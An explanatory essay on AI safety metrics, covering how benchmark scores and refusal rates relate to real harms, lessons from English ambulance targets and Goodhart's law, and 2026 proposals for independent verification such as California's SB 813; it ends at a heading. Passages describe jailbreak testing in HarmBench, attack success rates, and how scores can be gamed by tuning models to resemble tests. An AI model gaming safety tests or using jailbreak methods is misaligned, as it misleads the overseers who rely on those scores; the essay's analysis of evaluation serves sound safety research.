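# Choosing AI safety metrics: measurable proxies and real-world harms

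## What is an AI safety metric, and how far is it from the harm?

An AI safety metric is a number that people use to judge how safe an AI system is. Examples include the refusal rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that a model declines, and the number of conversations that an automatic filter flags in a month. Most of these numbers come from evaluations, which are tests that a developer or an outside group runs on a model before or after release. Many evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a rule for marking the answers. The marking is usually simple. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 relied mainly or entirely on sorting responses into two categories, such as harmful and harmless, and reporting the share in one of them.

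Developers do not all define the term the same way. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as one that measures a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, as distinct from its specific capabilities. In practice, developers also rely heavily on capability tests. The LessWrong post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* points out that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all publish results on dangerous capabilities as grounds for calling their models safe. Both kinds of measurement count as safety metrics in the ordinary sense, because people use both to judge safety.

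### What people use the numbers for

The most important use of safety metrics is in deciding whether to release a model. Anthropic says its evaluations help it decide whether a model is ready to deploy, which safeguards to ship with it, and what the next round of safety training should address. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes how the company tracks flags for misbehaviour during training and uses them to help decide whether to continue, modify or pause a run.

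Anthropic's testing of its model Claude Mythos 5.2 is an example of using numbers in such a decision. Participants used the model on a research problem about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), and 13 of 16 said that they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders had yet to score any report from these exercises above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross the second of its thresholds for biological risk. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the conclusion but asks what higher number would have changed it. The same question applies to many other metrics. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures of AI ethics principles from 257 papers, and only about 27% came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result.

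People also use metrics to compare models. When Anthropic calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means, by its own account, that the model scored better on a set of evaluations someone built. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) note in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* that benchmark results influence which models customers adopt and what researchers study next.

Regulators need measurements too. The EU's AI Act and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk framework both emphasize measurement protocols and thresholds for unacceptable behaviour, as Rismani and colleagues observe. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for mandatory testing by government agencies or third parties they license, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. For now, companies do much of the testing themselves, according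 to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. However, Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, finds that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators.

The public mostly sees AI safety metrics in developers' own documents. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports its overall judgement of risk with a series of numbered claims, including that "expected harm from known misalignment is low" (misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend). This claim is about the world outside the laboratory, so it takes several steps to reach it from a test score.

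### From a request to a loss

Harm that starts with a user's request follows a chain of five links: the request, the model's answer, the user's use of that answer, the resulting event in the world, and the event's severity. The model may refuse the request, the user may do nothing with the answer, or the user may try to use it and fail. If the attempt succeeds, the harm to the victim may be slight or severe.

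An outcome is a change in the world that matters to people for its own sake, such as a death, an injury or a financial loss. A proxy is something people measure in place of an outcome because it is easier to observe. Many of the metrics available to evaluators are imperfect proxies for the actual risk, according to an explainer by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. For example, evaluators do not carry out a biological attack to see whether a model helps, so they measure an earlier step, such as whether the model can supply relevant information or shorten the planning of a hypothetical attack.

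The following invented figures illustrate the links. Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests for help with fraud in one year and answers 5% of them. Users act on 20% of the answers, 1% of those attempts succeed, and each success costs a victim $2,000. The last column of the table lists the kinds of metric relevant to each link.

| Link | Invented figure | What remains | Kind of metric |
|---|---|---|---|
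| Request | 1,000,000 a year | 1,000,000 requests | Rate in production |
| Answer | 5% answered | 50,000 answers | Benchmark score; rate in production |
| Use | 20% used | 10,000 attempts | Human-subject study |
| Event | 1% successful | 100 frauds | Human-subject study (staged); incident count; outcome statistic |
| Severity | $2,000 each | $200,000 lost | Outcome statistic |

Multiplying the five figures gives a total loss of $200,000. The average loss is $4 per answered request, but only one answer in 500 causes any loss, and it may be impossible to tell which one from the text.

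Yu and colleagues use published figures for a calculation of this kind, estimating what copyright claims might cost a chatbot's operator. They start with HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, in which the model GPT-4 Turbo failed on 0.6% of copyright items. They then assume that about 1% of queries are relevant attempts to get round the safeguards, that about 0.2% of infringements lead to legal action, that a medium-sized platform handles about 3.6 million queries a year, and that damages average about $31,600. The result is on the order of $10,000 a year. They offer it only as an illustration, and the inputs are too rough to support much more. Assuming a million daily users, or damages at the high end, raises their estimate by a factor of a hundred to a thousand. The estimate also covers only the operator's legal bill, so an infringement that nobody pursues counts as zero, however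 much it harmed the work's author.

### Where the kinds of metric sit

A benchmark score estimates the second link, using test requests in place of real ones. In the invented case, a good fraud benchmark would give a score near 5%, provided its test requests resemble what fraudsters actually type. The score gives no information about the later links.

Human-subject studies can measure steps closer to the harm. CSET separates evaluations of a model's outputs from "contextual" evaluations, which examine what people do with the model. Contextual evaluations include uplift studies, in which testers attempt a task with and without access to a model and researchers compare the results. These studies can cover both how people use an answer and a staged version of the event, with volunteers in place of criminals.

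A rate in production comes from the developer's records of real use, which show how many requests per million are of a given kind and how many of those were answered. The requests are genuine, which is a large advantage over a benchmark, but the rate still depends on what users happen to ask and on which failures the monitors can detect, as OpenAI acknowledges about its own monitoring. It also normally doesn't cover what happens after the answer. The developer of the invented chatbot could count the 50,000 answers but would have little idea which 100 of them ended in a theft.

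Incident counts start from events that somebody noticed, connected to an AI system and reported. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) mentions two collections of such events, the AI Incident Database and one that the OECD keeps. An outcome statistic, such as a country's yearly fraud losses, counts losses whether or not anyone noticed that AI was involved, so it doesn't separate out the losses that involved AI. The $200,000 would be part of a much larger total that also includes frauds involving no chatbot.

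A safety metric has a distance from the model and a distance from the harm, and reducing one tends to increase the other. A benchmark score is close to the model and far from the harm. If it changes between two versions of a model tested under the same conditions, the model is the likely cause, but the effect on victims is unknown. National fraud losses are the harm, or nearly so, but a change in them could have many causes.

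Weidinger and colleagues address the first distance by adding context in three layers. For misinformation, a capability test can show whether a model tends to produce false statements. Finding out whether readers believe those statements takes a study of people, because belief depends on who uses the system and how the product presents its output. Researchers have to study the effect on public trust in the media separately, because it also depends on institutions such as fact-checkers. Weidinger and colleagues surveyed existing evaluations in 2023 and found that most were in the first layer, capability testing.

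Among 791 measures, Rismani and colleagues found no case in which anyone had empirically traced a measurement of a single component, such as the model or its training data, to a harm that users experienced. They distinguish such harms from hazards, which are conditions in which some property of the system is outside acceptable limits and harm becomes possible. Their database searches ended in August 2023 and the papers deal mostly with fairness, transparency, privacy and trust, so the finding does not settle whether newer tests of cyber or biological risk have been traced to harm.

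### What a score measures, and how often it matters

A metric can fail to measure even the property it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into a phenomenon, such as multi-step mathematical reasoning; a task chosen to represent it, such as school word problems; and a way of scoring the answers, such as exact match with the right number. Construct validity is the degree to which the score reflects the property that the benchmark's makers say it measures. Safety testing involves more steps, and Yu and colleagues speak of a "proxy-of-a-proxy", in which an abstract idea of safety is turned into a set of prompts and the responses are turned into a number.

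*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) gives an example from biology. If a model can find errors that testers planted in published laboratory protocols, that is not direct evidence that it can help someone whose experiment has failed. The two abilities may overlap, but a report that infers the second from the first should state that inference.

A metric's construct validity is separate from its distance from the outcome. A benchmark might perfectly measure a model's willingness to write scam letters without measuring how much money people lose.

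The other thing a score leaves out is prevalence, meaning how common a kind of request, behaviour or harm is in real use. A benchmark with 100 items on self-harm and 100 on sexual content treats the two as equally frequent. To correct for this, Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of requests that a model does not refuse by the prevalence of such requests in real conversations. They try it on Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, with prevalence figures from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The model refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content, so its failure rate was about seven times higher on the second. Requests for sexual content were also over a hundred times more common (5.93% of queries against 0.05%). Put through the formula, these inputs give roughly 1 unrefused self-harm request per 100,000 queries and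 9 unrefused sexual requests per 1,000, a ratio of about 800. (The paper prints 1.2 per 1,000 for sexual content, which does not follow from its own formula.)

Risk depends on severity as well as frequency. One bad answer to a suicidal user may matter more than many explicit stories, and neither the refusal rate nor the corrected figure measures severity.

### Why halving the answers need not halve the loss

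Suppose the developer of the hypothetical chatbot improves its safeguards, and the share of fraud requests it answers falls from 5% to 2.5%. If every other link stays the same, 25,000 answers lead to 5,000 attempts and 50 successful frauds, and the loss drops to $100,000. The outcome halves along with the proxy. This result depends on the other links staying the same, and there are good reasons to expect them to change.

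Users who are refused may go elsewhere. The 25,000 requests that the chatbot now declines would have produced 50 frauds. If half of the people behind those frauds get equally good help from another chatbot, 25 of the frauds happen anyway, and victims' total losses fall by only a quarter, to $150,000. The developer's records would still be consistent with a fall of half, because they don't show what users do after a refusal. CSET makes a related point about capability tests, which can show that a model can provide certain information but not how easily people could find it elsewhere.

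The safeguards may also mainly stop people who were unlikely to succeed anyway. An average success rate of 1% can include many clumsy users who almost never succeed and a few skilled ones who often do. If the new filter mostly catches the clumsy users' requests, the answers that still get through might account for 80 of the original 100 frauds. The loss would then be $160,000, even though the refusal metric improved by the same amount as before.

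The model may also have changed. Developers tend to release new safeguards together with a more capable model, and better-written scam letters fool more people. If the share of scam requests the chatbot answers halves but the letters' success rate rises from 1% to 2%, there are still 100 frauds, and victims lose the same $200,000 as the year before. Losses can also fall without any change to the chatbot. If banks start delaying suspicious transfers and this stops half of the frauds that would have succeeded, losses halve.

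The starting figure of $200,000 also overstates the loss that the chatbot added. It is the total loss from frauds in which the chatbot's answers played a part, and some of those fraudsters would have managed with a search engine and a template letter. We can't calculate the size of the overstatement from the five figures.

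## What makes a measure worth having?

A company can use profit as a single measure of its success. Public bodies have no comparable measure, because schools, street cleaning and nuclear safety each serve several aims and nobody pays a market price for the results. Schuster's *Performance, not theatre* describes measurement in government as "riddled with tension" because governments want to show success but have no ready measure of it. AI developers earn revenue, but revenue doesn't measure safety, so when they judge safety, they are in much the same position as a public agency. Public managers have worked on this problem for decades, and AI developers can learn from their methods and mistakes.

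### Inputs, activities, outputs and outcomes

Performance measurement in public services usually separates four stages. Inputs are the resources an organisation uses, activities are what its staff do with them, outputs are the services that result, and outcomes, in the sense used above, come last.

| Stage | Ambulance service | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Budget, vehicles, crews | Safety budget, staff, computing time |
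| Activities | Taking calls, sending vehicles | Safety training, testing, monitoring |
| Outputs | Patients reached, and how quickly | Answers and refusals, accounts closed |
| Outcomes | Survival and recovery | Frauds, injuries and attacks, or their absence |

An organisation has less control over each stage than over the one before. An ambulance service decides how to divide its budget between vehicles and crews, but a patient's survival also depends on the illness, how soon a bystander called and the hospital. Inputs and activities are therefore easy to report and hard to interpret. A developer that doubles its safety staff has changed an input, and one that runs forty evaluations before a release has carried out an activity. Either developer's model could still be dangerous. Outcomes such as national fraud losses plainly matter, but they are hard to attribute to any one organisation.

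In the earlier example of the chatbot and the fraudsters, the 50,000 answers are outputs and the 100 thefts are outcomes. Benchmark scores and rates in production both measure outputs, so choosing a safety metric often means deciding whether an output is close enough to the harm to be worth counting.

### Significance, quantifiability and affordability

Three tests help determine whether a measure is worth having. Significance is how much the thing measured matters to the people affected. Quantifiability is whether different people would count or scale it the same way. Affordability is whether the result is worth the money, time and intrusion that measuring it requires.

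Many measures pass two of these tests and fail the other. Anyone can count the pages of a safety report in a minute, but the number has almost no significance. A loss of public trust in the news is significant, but two research teams could scale it differently and disagree about whether it had got worse. A developer could learn a lot about harm by ringing a random sample of users every month and asking what they had done with the chatbot's answers. The replies would be significant and countable, but the calls would be slow, expensive and intrusive, and users who had committed fraud would probably lie.

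How much to spend on a measure depends on how its result will be used. A million dollars is little to spend on a trial that could stop the release of a model that helps people make weapons. Even a dashboard that costs almost nothing is a waste if no reading on it would change anyone's decision.

Published checklists cover the same concerns as the three tests, but under more headings. A 2004 World Bank handbook says indicators should be clear, relevant, economic, adequate and monitorable (CREAM). "Relevant" is close to significance and "economic" to affordability. "Clear" and "monitorable" together cover quantifiability, since they require an unambiguous definition and a figure that an outsider can check. *Choosing the Right FABRIC* (2001), a UK Treasury guide, says performance information should be focused, appropriate, balanced, robust, integrated and cost-effective.

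Both lists also include a criterion that the three tests leave out, which applies to a set of measures as a whole. "Adequate" in CREAM means that the indicators give enough information to judge performance, and "balanced" in FABRIC means that the measures cover all the significant areas of an organisation's work. A refusal rate could pass all three tests and still be a poor basis for calling a model safe, because it doesn't measure whether the model writes insecure code or acts against its instructions. Schuster makes the same point about public services, and recommends that governments count a wider range of things and add qualitative evidence for what they can't count.

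### What managers can observe

Whether a good measure exists depends partly on the kind of work. In *Bureaucracy* (1989), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted government agencies by whether managers can observe what their staff do each day and whether they can observe the results. Wilson called the daily work "outputs", but it is closer to what the table above lists as activities.

| | Managers can observe outcomes | Managers cannot observe outcomes |
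|---|---|---|
| **Managers can observe the work** | Production agency, such as a tax office | Procedural agency, such as an army in peacetime |
| **Managers cannot observe the work** | Craft agency, such as a detective bureau | Coping agency, such as a school or a police patrol |

Agencies differ in whether managers can observe the work, its results, both or neither. A tax office can count both the returns its clerks process and the money that comes in. Detectives work out of sight, but their superiors can see whether a case ends in an arrest. An army in peacetime can watch its soldiers drill without learning whether they would win a war. In Wilson's account, procedural agencies like this end up managing by the rule book, because managers can check only whether people followed the procedure. Teachers and patrolling officers work largely unobserved, and their effect on a child or a neighbourhood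 is hard to separate from other influences.

On safety, an AI developer is mostly what Wilson calls a procedural organisation. It can read its model's answers and log every test, but it rarely finds out what a user did next. Wilson's account suggests that such an organisation will report the tests it ran and the safeguards it installed, and much of what developers publish does this. Some harms are easier to observe, however. If a model deletes a customer's files, the customer will probably complain, and the developer can then see both what the model did and the harm it caused.

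### The eight-minute ambulance target

English ambulance services show what happens when the three tests conflict. In the early 2000s, a national target required each regional ambulance trust to reach 75% of its category A calls, those in which a life might be in immediate danger, within eight minutes. For serious calls without an immediate danger to life, the target was 95% within 19 minutes.

From 2002 the government also gave each trust a rating of zero to three stars, which depended partly on the eight-minute target. It publicly named trusts with no stars as failing, and their chief executives risked losing their jobs. Trusts with three stars received public praise and more freedom to run their own affairs. *What's measured is what matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes the wider system that included these ratings as combining targets with "an element of terror", and compares it to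 Soviet planning.

Response time did very well on two of the tests. It took little extra work to collect, because control rooms already handled the times of calls and arrivals. It also looked easy to count, though people still need to agree on when the clock starts. If one trust starts it when someone answers the phone and another starts it 90 seconds later, when the crew sets off, the same nine-minute wait misses the target in the first trust and meets it in the second. Response time was significant too, up to a point, since patients in danger want help quickly, but they also want competent treatment, which the target did not cover.

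The share of patients reached in time went up after the ratings began. According to Schuster, some of the rise came from trusts falsifying recorded times by hand. Trusts also stationed ambulances nearer to the patients they could reach within the limit, which left other patients waiting much longer.

Suppose an ambulance trust receives 10,000 category A calls a year and reaches 7,200 of them, or 72%, within eight minutes. It needs 300 more to meet its 75% target. If at least 300 ambulances arrived between eight and nine minutes after the call, a manager can change 300 of those recorded times to seven minutes and 59 seconds. The trust would then report 75%, even though no ambulance reached a patient any sooner.

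Alternatively, the trust can move vehicles from the countryside to the edge of a city. Suppose this cuts the wait for 500 city patients from nine minutes to seven, and lengthens it for 200 rural patients from seven minutes to 20. The number reached in time rises by a net 300, so the trust again reports exactly 75%, this time honestly. In total, the city patients wait 1,000 fewer minutes and the rural patients wait 2,600 more. Whether more patients died as a result would depend on who those 700 people were and what was wrong with them, which the response-time figure doesn't include.

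The cut-off also matters, because a target of this form counts a wait of eight minutes and one second the same as a wait of 40 minutes. Once a crew is going to be late, the trust gains nothing on the target by hurrying. Callers not covered by a target can fare even worse. Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service* reports that there was no target for "green" patients, whose need was not immediate, and that some waited several hours.

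In principle, the government could have measured how many patients survived, which matters far more than how quickly ambulances arrived. Bevan and Hood explain the difficulty in a second article, *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, which sorts health measures into three groups. Some are "dials", such as waiting times, which managers can read more or less directly. A larger group, including mortality, are "tin openers", which means a bad figure is a reason to investigate but may be a false alarm, and a good figure may hide a real problem. For example, a trust with older and sicker patients will have more deaths however good its crews are. The largest group, which includes much of the quality of clinical care, has no usable data at all. The government chose response times, which it could read easily, and made careers depend on them.

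A later review replaced the targets rather than abolishing them. Public Finance explains that abolishing them was not politically possible because people would have thought the government did not care about the service. The reviewers consulted ambulance staff and patients' groups and designed new targets around what patients needed. They shortened the limit for the most urgent calls from eight minutes to seven, and counted the time until the right vehicle arrived. The new measure was a little harder to collect because someone had to decide which vehicle was the right one, but it was closer to what a patient would care about.

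### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Two social scientists described this pattern in general terms in the 1970s. The British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people try to use it for control. Goodhart's law is better known in a later wording, that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. Campbell's law, which the American psychologist Donald Campbell proposed when writing about the evaluation of social programmes, holds that the more people rely on a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it was meant to monitor.

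Goodhart's law and Campbell's law overlap, but Campbell's also covers damage to the service itself. If a manager alters a recorded ambulance response time, the record becomes less accurate, as Goodhart's law predicts, but the patient's wait doesn't change. The target can also lead a trust to move its ambulances in ways that make rural patients wait longer.

Suppose a team has ten hours a week to spend. Each hour of real improvement adds one point to its score and one unit of benefit to the public, while each hour spent on appearances adds three points and no benefit.

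- While nothing depends on the score, the team has no reason to bother with appearances. It spends all ten hours on improvement, for a score of 10 and a benefit of 10.
- Then its managers demand a score of 20. Real work alone can't produce that, but five hours of each kind can, since 5 + 15 = 20. The benefit is now 5.

The benefit has halved even though the score has doubled. Before the target was set, an analyst comparing teams of different sizes would have correctly found a perfect correlation between score and benefit. That correlation depended on how teams behaved when the score had no consequences, and the target changed their behavior. A good historical correlation is therefore not enough to justify turning a measure into a target.

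In the same model, a target should work when gaming it is harder than improving the service. If an hour on appearances added only half a point, the team would have no reason to spend time on it and would improve the service instead. The damage from gaming also depends on the size of the rewards and penalties. In AI, gaming can be very easy. A developer can raise a refusal rate by training its model on requests that resemble the test, which takes much less effort than making the model behave well in situations nobody has anticipated. Even without intending to deceive anyone, a developer that trains several versions of a model and keeps the one with the best score will tend to keep whichever version happens to suit the test.

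Schuster writes that organisations in public services game measures by taking the easy cases, concentrating on people just short of a cut-off, or timing their effort for when someone is measuring. His main remedy for outright falsification is never to rely solely on data from the people being evaluated. He suggests audits, third-party figures and user reports. Most AI safety metrics do poorly on this criterion because the developer runs the test, marks it and decides what to publish.

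### What targets achieved

The English targets may still have shortened hospital waits. The countries of the UK run separate health services, so researchers could compare England, which used targets with heavy penalties, with others that did not. LSE, where Bevan is a professor, calls this a natural experiment with clear-cut results: by 2002, hospital waiting times had fallen in England and risen in Wales. Funding and goals were broadly similar in the countries Bevan compared, so the difference in enforcement is a plausible cause.

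The same account cites evidence that English hospitals and ambulance services gamed their ratings, so part of the fall in England may not be real. But English gaming cannot explain why waits got longer in Wales, which suggests that waits in England might also have grown without the targets. A comparison of hospital waits in two countries is weak support for a general rule, and a shorter wait is still an output. Even so, it is better evidence than an improvement in one country's figures after a target was introduced.

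Schuster concludes that the star ratings for ambulances brought citizens no more value. Bevan and Hood take a more cautious and better supported position. They argue that when reported figures meet a target and gaming is possible, neither the government nor the public can tell which of four situations they are in. Performance is as desired everywhere, including where it isn't measured, in only one of the four. Some trusts may really have become faster, but the star ratings gave outsiders no way of knowing which ones. This loss of information is a drawback of the target even if the average patient was better off.

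The same number can therefore be worth having for one use and harmful in another. Response times help a trust find out where its delays are, but they became unreliable when jobs depended on them and the trusts themselves supplied the figures. Schuster recommends using performance information more for learning than for reward and punishment. Regulators of dangerous technology can only partly follow this advice, because at some point they need a number they can use to stop a release.

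### Should government fix the outcome or the method?

In 2026 this became a practical question for AI policy. Several proposals would have outside organisations check AI models instead of relying on developers to judge their own work, but they differ over what government should set in advance. One option is an outcome standard, where government decides how safe a system must be and experts choose the tests. The other is a method standard, where government decides how systems must be checked but doesn't set the level of safety they must reach.

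Fathom, a non-profit group, is the main advocate of outcome standards. It promotes independent verification organisations, private bodies that would compete to test AI systems under a government licence. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that outcome standards are the stronger choice because "they fix what 'safe enough' means, rather than only how to measure it". Fathom wants verifiers to examine the models themselves with their own tools, and compares this to an independent crash test. It would make participation compulsory for catastrophic risks, but prefers a voluntary scheme for ordinary harm to people and property, with legal clarity and access to insurance as incentives.

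Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* summarises a workshop the group held in Paris in February 2026. It argues that detailed government rules tend to reward compliance with procedure, and that current tests concentrate on harms people already know how to measure. A typical evaluation uses a handful of prompts, for instance, while some real failures appear only after hundreds of turns of conversation. Writing those tests into law would lock in their blind spots, whereas specifying the required result would give verifiers a reason to build better tests.

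Anthropic (2026) takes a position between the two in its Advanced AI Framework, published in June. The framework would require the largest developers to test for four kinds of catastrophic risk (biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three) and to engage at least one independent evaluator. The evaluator would publish a review of the developer's risk report and say whether it disagreed. Among several options for enforcement, Anthropic describes an agency that could act on any of four violations. Three concern method: the reports are missing, the evaluator was unqualified or had an interest in the result, or the evaluator had too little time or access. Only the fourth, which applies when an assessment finds that a model poses "a significant risk of catastrophic harm" even with its safeguards in place, concerns the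 level of danger.

The framework does not put a number on "significant". One of its optional safeguards against overreach would also bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk, so the developer and the evaluator would decide what counts as significant. Anthropic's framework does not name the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, or give any agency the task of defining an acceptable outcome, although Fathom's article states that Anthropic would have CAISI set the safety outcomes. Amodei's essay from the same month goes further in tone. In a passage that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes, he compares AI to aircraft and wants government to block models that "do not meet high standards of safety", a phrase that does not specify a level either.

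OpenAI puts more weight on method. In OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the company proposes three layers of checking:

- A third party that the developer hires would audit its compliance with safety requirements every year.
- Organisations that CAISI has certified would carry out periodic technical assessments, using standards that CAISI develops.
- CAISI itself would evaluate the most capable models before release, once it has the staff and expertise.

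Under this plan, CAISI could recommend changes but not approve or block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Developers would have to explain why any remaining risk was "appropriately managed". The government would have a lot of influence over how people measure risk, but the developer would decide how much to accept.

Fathom ranks OpenAI's plan as the weakest on independence because developers would hire their own auditor. This is a fair criticism of the yearly audit, but it leaves out the assessments by certified bodies. OpenAI's position also seems to have changed since June. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, writes that governments should establish "shared safety bars" for when development should slow or stop. These would be a kind of outcome standard, although Lehane doesn't say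 where any of the bars should be.

| | Who decides how much risk is acceptable? | Who chooses the tests? | Could government stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fathom | Government | Licensed verifiers | Yes, by some mechanism still to be settled |
| Anthropic | Largely the developer and evaluator, under a broad standard | The developer, with an independent evaluator | Yes, under some of the options |
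| OpenAI (June) | The developer | CAISI, for its own evaluations and the standards for certified assessors | No |
| California's SB 813 | The law does not settle this | Each verifier proposes its own | The law gives no such power |

Method standards are not a fully settled alternative. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what an outside evaluation should disclose: the system tested, its tools, the techniques used to draw out its abilities, the resources available and the checks on the results. This disclosure makes evaluations easier to compare, but a report could include every item and still describe a test of the wrong thing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary that shares its title with OpenAI's blueprint, objects that the most important requirements depend on methods "that do not yet exist".

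### What California's SB 813 requires

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, a law on independent verification, on 9 September 2026. Fathom sponsored the bill, and OpenAI was among its late supporters. The final text does not contain an outcome standard, though earlier drafts came closer to one.

The March 2025 version of SB 813 offered developers civil immunity for harms caused by a model that a designated private body had certified, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Such a body had to present a plan that ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk", according to the summaries of successive versions collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). By June 2026 the bill no longer offered immunity, and it would have had a state commission write "advanced safety standards". According to the Assembly committee's analysis, systems meeting these standards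 would have to achieve "demonstrable outcomes" for safety, and the criteria included whether a system had reached a level of risk appropriate to its purpose and to the severity and likelihood of harm.

The signed text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, no longer includes the commission or the demonstrable outcomes. Under it, the state's Government Operations Agency designates auditors as IVOs if they have shown expertise in assessing AI risks and in identifying the metrics used in the assessment. An applicant must submit "the benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" it proposes to use. It must also manage conflicts of interest and stay independent of the companies it assesses. Those companies may pay it at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. Each year, the IVO reports to the agency and the legislature on its standards and methods.

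The law does not require developers to hire an IVO or undergo an audit, and it sets no level of safety that a model must reach. The state designates the auditors but lets them choose their methods, so the law is not quite a method standard either. Two IVOs could measure the same risk differently and both keep their designation. The agency must convene working groups on standards that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and these may lead to more agreement on methods over time.

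Developers have some reason to take part. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under a standard identified through the law is relevant to the case but not conclusive. *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, a law firm commentary on Mondaq, says the exact meaning of this is unclear but courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. A developer that wanted this benefit at the lowest cost could look for an IVO with undemanding metrics. The rule against payment by result would not prevent this, because the developer can compare proposed methods before hiring an IVO.

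Anthropic calls this problem "evaluator shopping" and suggests that agencies rate evaluators on their rigour and assign the best ones to developers at random. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for standard terms of engagement that prevent it and a separate body to check the auditors. They also argue that auditors should set their own metrics instead of only confirming tests that the company picked. SB 813 lets auditors do that, but it does not require random assignment or otherwise stop a company from picking its auditor.

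To keep audits affordable, the law also says that the agency should, where practicable, accept audits a company has already undergone for similar purposes. This will probably save companies significant money, according to Mondaq's commentary, but the older audits may cover something less significant. For example, an audit can confirm that a company has documented its risk management procedures without anyone testing what its models do.

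The details may change soon. On 18 September Newsom issued an order that moved the deadline for the IVO criteria from January 2028 to 1 May 2027. He also asked for expert recommendations by 16 November 2026 on stronger measures, including stationing IVOs inside AI companies, having them verify the companies' risk assessments, and expanding incident reporting.

### Where an outcome standard can work

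Fathom is right that somebody has to decide what is safe enough. If government doesn't, the developer or its auditor will, and the public may never learn what level they chose. A method standard alone can't solve this problem. The same problem appeared in Anthropic's biological testing, where, as thezvi pointed out, readers could not tell what score would have changed the decision.

But the outcome standards in these proposals concern risk rather than actual deaths or losses. Fathom wants verifiers to confirm that a system "does not pose a threat of catastrophic harm", which they have to judge before the harm occurs. If government forbade AI systems to contribute to a mass-casualty attack, every developer would comply until the first attack. Until then, a verifier would have nothing to count, so it would fall back on capability tests and reviews of safeguards, and its judgment would depend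 on how good those proxies were. In Wilson's terms, a law can't turn a procedural organisation into a production agency by announcing that outcomes are what matter.

For catastrophic risks, then, government should state the level of risk it will accept, so that a result can count as a failure, and set minimum requirements for the evidence, so that a developer can't pass by choosing an easy test. The ambulance target had a precise threshold, but its requirements for evidence were weak because the government let the trusts record their own response times. SB 813 sets some requirements for evidence, in its rules on independence and expertise, but doesn't state an acceptable level of risk.

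Outcome standards are more likely to work for common harms to consumers. If a product injures people or loses them money often enough, the state can count complaints, claims and hospital visits without relying on the developer's records, although tracing them to the product is still difficult. Connecticut may be the first place to try them. In 2026, its legislature passed a bill that sets up a voluntary IVO pilot under the Department of Consumer Protection. According to a Fathom press release, the government sets the safety outcomes and licensed experts verify whether products meet them. The department could define those outcomes as fewer injuries or smaller losses among customers, or it could settle for a test score.

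## What do refusal rates and safety benchmark scores leave out?

A government that settled for a test score might well use one from a refusal benchmark, which measures how often a model declines harmful requests. HarmBench, released in 2024, is a typical example. The people who run it have to make several choices to produce a single percentage, which leaves out much of what makes an answer harmful.

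### How HarmBench produces a score

The benchmark starts with 400 requests that a safe model should decline. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) analysed 398 of them. Of these, 199 ask directly for something harmful, 99 place the request inside a longer scenario, and 100 ask the model to reproduce copyrighted text.

A tester sends each request to the model, either as written or reworked with a jailbreak, and saves the answer. A jailbreak is a technique for getting around a model's safeguards, such as presenting the request as part of a story.

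A judge then marks the answers. HELM Safety, a public leaderboard from Stanford University, includes HarmBench. The 81 models on the leaderboard gave more than 32,000 answers to HarmBench, too many to mark by hand, so HELM Safety uses two other language models as judges. Each judge grades every answer on a five-point scale.

The last step is to turn the marks into one number, and the choice of rule can change that number a great deal. HELM Safety averages the marks. In their own analysis, Stewart and colleagues counted an answer as a pass only if both judges gave it the top mark. Suppose both judges give the top mark to 70 answers out of 100, and for each of the other 30, one judge gives the top mark and the other gives the next mark down. If the five marks are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, the average is 0.96, but only 70% of the answers pass.

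Some benchmarks report a refusal rate and others an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that testers got the model to fulfill. The two don't always add up to 100%. If a model refuses 320 of 400 harmful requests, fulfills 60 and gives vague or useless replies to the other 20, its refusal rate is 80% and its attack success rate is 15%.

An attack success rate also depends on how many times the testers try. If each jailbreak attempt has an independent 5% chance of working on a request, ten attempts give about a 40% chance that at least one works (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The same model could therefore have a reported rate of 5% or 40%.

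### What most benchmarks don't test

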